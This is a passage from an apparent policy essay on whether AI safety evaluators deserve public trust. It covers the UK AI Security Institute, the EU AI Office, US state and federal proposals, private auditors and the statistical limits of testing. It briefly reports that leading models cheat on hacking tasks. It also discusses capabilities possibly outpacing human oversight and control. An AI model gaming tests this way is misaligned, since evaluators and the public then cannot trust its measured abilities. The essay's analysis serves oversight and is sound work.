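The directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They think AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". They can't tell whether AI will build more capable AI without human involvement. A further passage, in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), says there is "no reliable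 evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports the institute's figures on cyberattacks. The length of the hacking tasks that AI could complete by itself used to double every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Over a year, tasks become almost three times as long if they double every eight months, and more than five times as long if they double every five.

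The letter is moderately good evidence of the institute's honesty. It admits a great deal of uncertainty and doesn't pretend that the institute's own field has the problem under control. But a warning that AI is becoming dangerous also strengthens the case for giving the institute more money. It also suited the prime minister, who had already said that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. A letter telling him that one of his own policies was unsafe would have been stronger evidence of independence.

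The institute is not formally independent of ministers. Its website describes it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no law protects its budget or its directors. In September the government appointed Jade Leung as both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Someone in both jobs can make sure ministers hear about a worrying test result, but may find it awkward if the institute's results show that the taskforce's advice was wrong.

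Parliament has had mixed success in questioning the institute. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a request for a meeting had still not been confirmed after almost two months. The institute gave evidence in October, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and then representatives of four large developers had testified (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). That order was useful because members could ask the institute about what the companies had just told them.

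### Does cooperation buy deeper access?

The British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, which may have helped it. A company that shares a model voluntarily can let researchers turn off the safeguards, talk to its engineers and report problems while there is still time to fix them. If the same researchers could fine the company, its lawyers would probably want to approve every answer, and it might hand over only what the law required. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's later report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), accepts that voluntary cooperation made the institute's "invaluable work" possible.

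The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in September. Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute regained access after 17 days. The request could explain some of that month's refusals more innocently than the suspicion that developers were punishing the institute for its harsh summer reports. But it is hardly more reassuring, because it means the institute can lose access through no fault of its own, even when the developer has no objection to the tests.

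How much this matters depends on which models developers hold back. As an invented example, suppose testers who cooperate with developers find 80% of the dangerous models they see, while testers who compel access see every model but find only 65% of the dangerous ones. If developers share everything, cooperation works better. If they withhold a quarter of the dangerous models, the cooperative testers find only 60% of the total (0.8 × 0.75). Cooperation does worse once developers withhold more than about 19% of the dangerous models, and a developer has most reason to withhold a model when it expects bad results.

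An institute with a legal right of access could still work informally with companies and use that right only when a company refused. The law could also give a separate regulator the power to punish, so that engineers could still speak fairly freely to the testers. They would speak less freely if the testers had to report everything, which is one reason to specify in advance, by law, what the testers must report.

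A harder problem for Britain is that most of the companies are American or Chinese. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a company that disliked the condition could simply not launch there. British businesses would then lose a useful product, while criminals abroad could still use it against them. Such a law would work better if the governments of several large markets passed it together.

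Britain has many regulators that deal with some effects of AI, but *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) found that no single body coordinates them. The report lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to see models, verify developers' safety claims independently, or halt a release. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". For now, if the AI Security Institute found a model dangerous and the developer disagreed, the institute could only tell ministers and the public.

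### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office is the only one of these bodies with strong legal powers over the most capable models. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

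If the Office suspects a problem, it can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can examine the model itself, ask for the source code and appoint independent experts. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and supplying misleading information is also an offence. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a danger. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

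These powers have gaps. A developer doesn't need the Office's permission to release a model, so the Office may not examine it until millions of people are using it. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Office is part of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, negotiates trade agreements and wants European companies to use more AI. The Office itself must both support AI development and police it. Britain's agriculture ministry had a similar combination of roles before the BSE crisis, and in neither case does the combination prove capture. But during trade talks with the United States, the Commission might hesitate to fine an American company, and outsiders would struggle to find out whether the talks were the reason.

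They would struggle partly because the Act doesn't require the Office to publish its evaluations. The Office has to publish a list of the riskiest models, but citizens can't learn from it whether anyone has tested those models properly. Four months is also too short to judge the Office's enforcement. Investigations into large technology companies usually take years, so the absence of a big fine by December 2026 could reflect either careful work or timidity.

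### Private auditors and the laws that will require them

Most private evaluators of frontier AI depend on the developer for access, and many also depend on it for money. METR, a nonprofit in California, says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free use of their models.

The developer may also control what readers see. When the prime minister read out the institute's letter, Liam Byrne, chair of the committee that examined the institute, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but readers can't tell unless a third party has seen the full text.

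American states have started to turn parts of this voluntary system into law. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting limit to 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. That is under 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, while the EU's fines can reach 3%.

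Illinois is the first American state to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

The Gujarat experiment suggests that an Illinois audit will deserve much more trust if the developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Before the audits begin, the state has about a year to train auditors and decide how to check a sample of their work.

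### Four designs for a federal regulator

Members of both parties want the federal government to do more about AI safety. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the Trump administration to require safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

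The news site Transformer (December 2026) compares three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. The Next Web (October 2026) describes that draft in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

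| Proposal | Power over a release | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | The government can block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | An advanced model needs approval before release | Stronger state laws remain in force |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | The government can block a model and limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for some harm their models do to third parties |
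| Anthropic's draft | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators need no license; some state laws give way |

The most important difference between the FRONTIER and MONITOR designs is what happens when the regulator does nothing. Suppose it has enough staff to examine 30 of the 50 advanced models that companies want to release in a year. If models need approval, the other 20 stay off the market, including any that are safe and useful. If the regulator has to act to block a model, all 20 reach the public unexamined. On the American centre's current budget, the number of unexamined models could be large under either design.

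A power to block also works poorly without standards. If the law doesn't say how much risk is too much, a strict regulator could unexpectedly block a developer that had tried hard to comply, and a regulator captured by industry could approve everything without breaking any rule.

Under the SAFE AI proposal, evaluators working inside the companies would see much more than visitors do. Unlike the aviation regulator's representatives at Boeing, they would be on the government's payroll. They might still grow fond of the company staff they saw every day, so moving them between companies every year or two would help.

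Anthropic's draft places the heaviest burden on the regulator. If a regulator believed that a model had a one in ten chance of helping someone cause a disaster within the next five years, delaying the release could be sensible, but the regulator would have trouble convincing a judge that the disaster was *imminent*. The draft would also let anybody act as an evaluator, which would make it easier for developers to find a lenient one. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part about state laws, calling its wording "not precise enough".

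Still, there is a case for involving a court. The three congressional proposals would put the regulator in the same department as CAISSI, and after the Supreme Court's Slaughter ruling the president could probably dismiss its head at will. A president could then have a rival's model blocked or a friend's approved. The more power a regulator has over releases, the more harm political control of it can do, so the MONITOR Act would need the strongest protection against interference. Requiring the regulator to publish every decision with its reasons, and allowing a quick appeal to a court, would help under any of the four designs.

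### What an honest test can't show

Even a skilled, independent and powerful body can report only what its tests can detect, and testing is getting harder. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

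At that rate, models would reach tasks that take people 216 hours in less than 11 months. To measure how long a task takes people, testers have to pay people to do it. Having five experts each spend 216 hours on one task would take 1,080 hours of skilled work, and a useful test has dozens of tasks. By the time the experts finish, the test may already be too easy for the newest model.

Laws are even slower. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the trend continued, the length of tasks AI can complete would double five times by then, to 32 times today's length, or more than five months of full-time work for a person. The trend could slow, but if a regulator plans its tests around today's models, they will probably be out of date when it opens.

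The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter, also warns that if AI speeds up its own development, capabilities could improve faster than anyone can measure them, assess the risks and test safety measures.

A second limit is the number of trials. Suppose testers ask a model 100 times to help with a dangerous task and it never succeeds. A model with a 3% success rate would still fail all 100 times in about one test out of 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the testers can't confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, if 10,000 people each tried once to misuse the model, about 300 would succeed. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to that version of the model, with the tools and instructions the testers gave it.

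A finding that a model can do something is stronger evidence than a finding that it can't. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, it can break into that computer, however incomplete the rest of the test was. Testers still have to check how it succeeded, because the British institute found that leading models cheat on hacking tasks, and a model that copied the answer may not have the skill. They can usually tell by reading the record of what the model did.

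In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues for public, standardised tests that include formal reasoning checks, similar to how a computer can confirm every step of a mathematical proof. Taylor founded the American centre and now runs an AI company, and so has both relevant experience and a possible commercial interest in the proposal. Formal checks are very reliable when people can state exactly what they want to prove, for example that a program never writes outside its own memory, but nobody knows how to state "will not help a terrorist" that precisely.

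### Which claims to believe

The public has good reason to believe the British institute when it reports that a model did something dangerous in a test. Its staff are capable, it describes its test conditions, and the developers it criticises have the motive and knowledge to point out mistakes. Other evaluators would also have a fair chance of noticing if its work became careless, so trust in these reports is at least partly warranted. But the institute's own letter gives people reason to doubt a conclusion that a model is safe. People also have no good reason to assume the institute has seen a particular new model unless it says so.

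The public has grounds for a narrower belief about the EU AI Office, that a developer faces a serious legal risk if it lies to the Office or ignores it. People can check this by reading the law. Outsiders cannot yet know whether the Office's staff would recognise a dangerous model, or whether the Commission would let them act against a powerful company.

The public's trust in CAISSI does not currently meet the definition of warranted trust, even if the centre does excellent work and deserves it. If its best testers left, the public would have almost no way of finding out and would trust the centre just as much. Officials with security clearances may be in a much better position to rely on it, because they can read its reports and question its staff. The centre could make the public's trust warranted fairly quickly by publishing summaries again and having a permanent director who can refuse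 requests from the White House.

It makes sense to judge private auditors' reports one by one, based on who paid for them and how much the auditors could see. An auditor with good access to a company's records can vouch that the company followed its own safety framework, but that doesn't show the framework is strict enough. The developer may not mention this difference in its press release.
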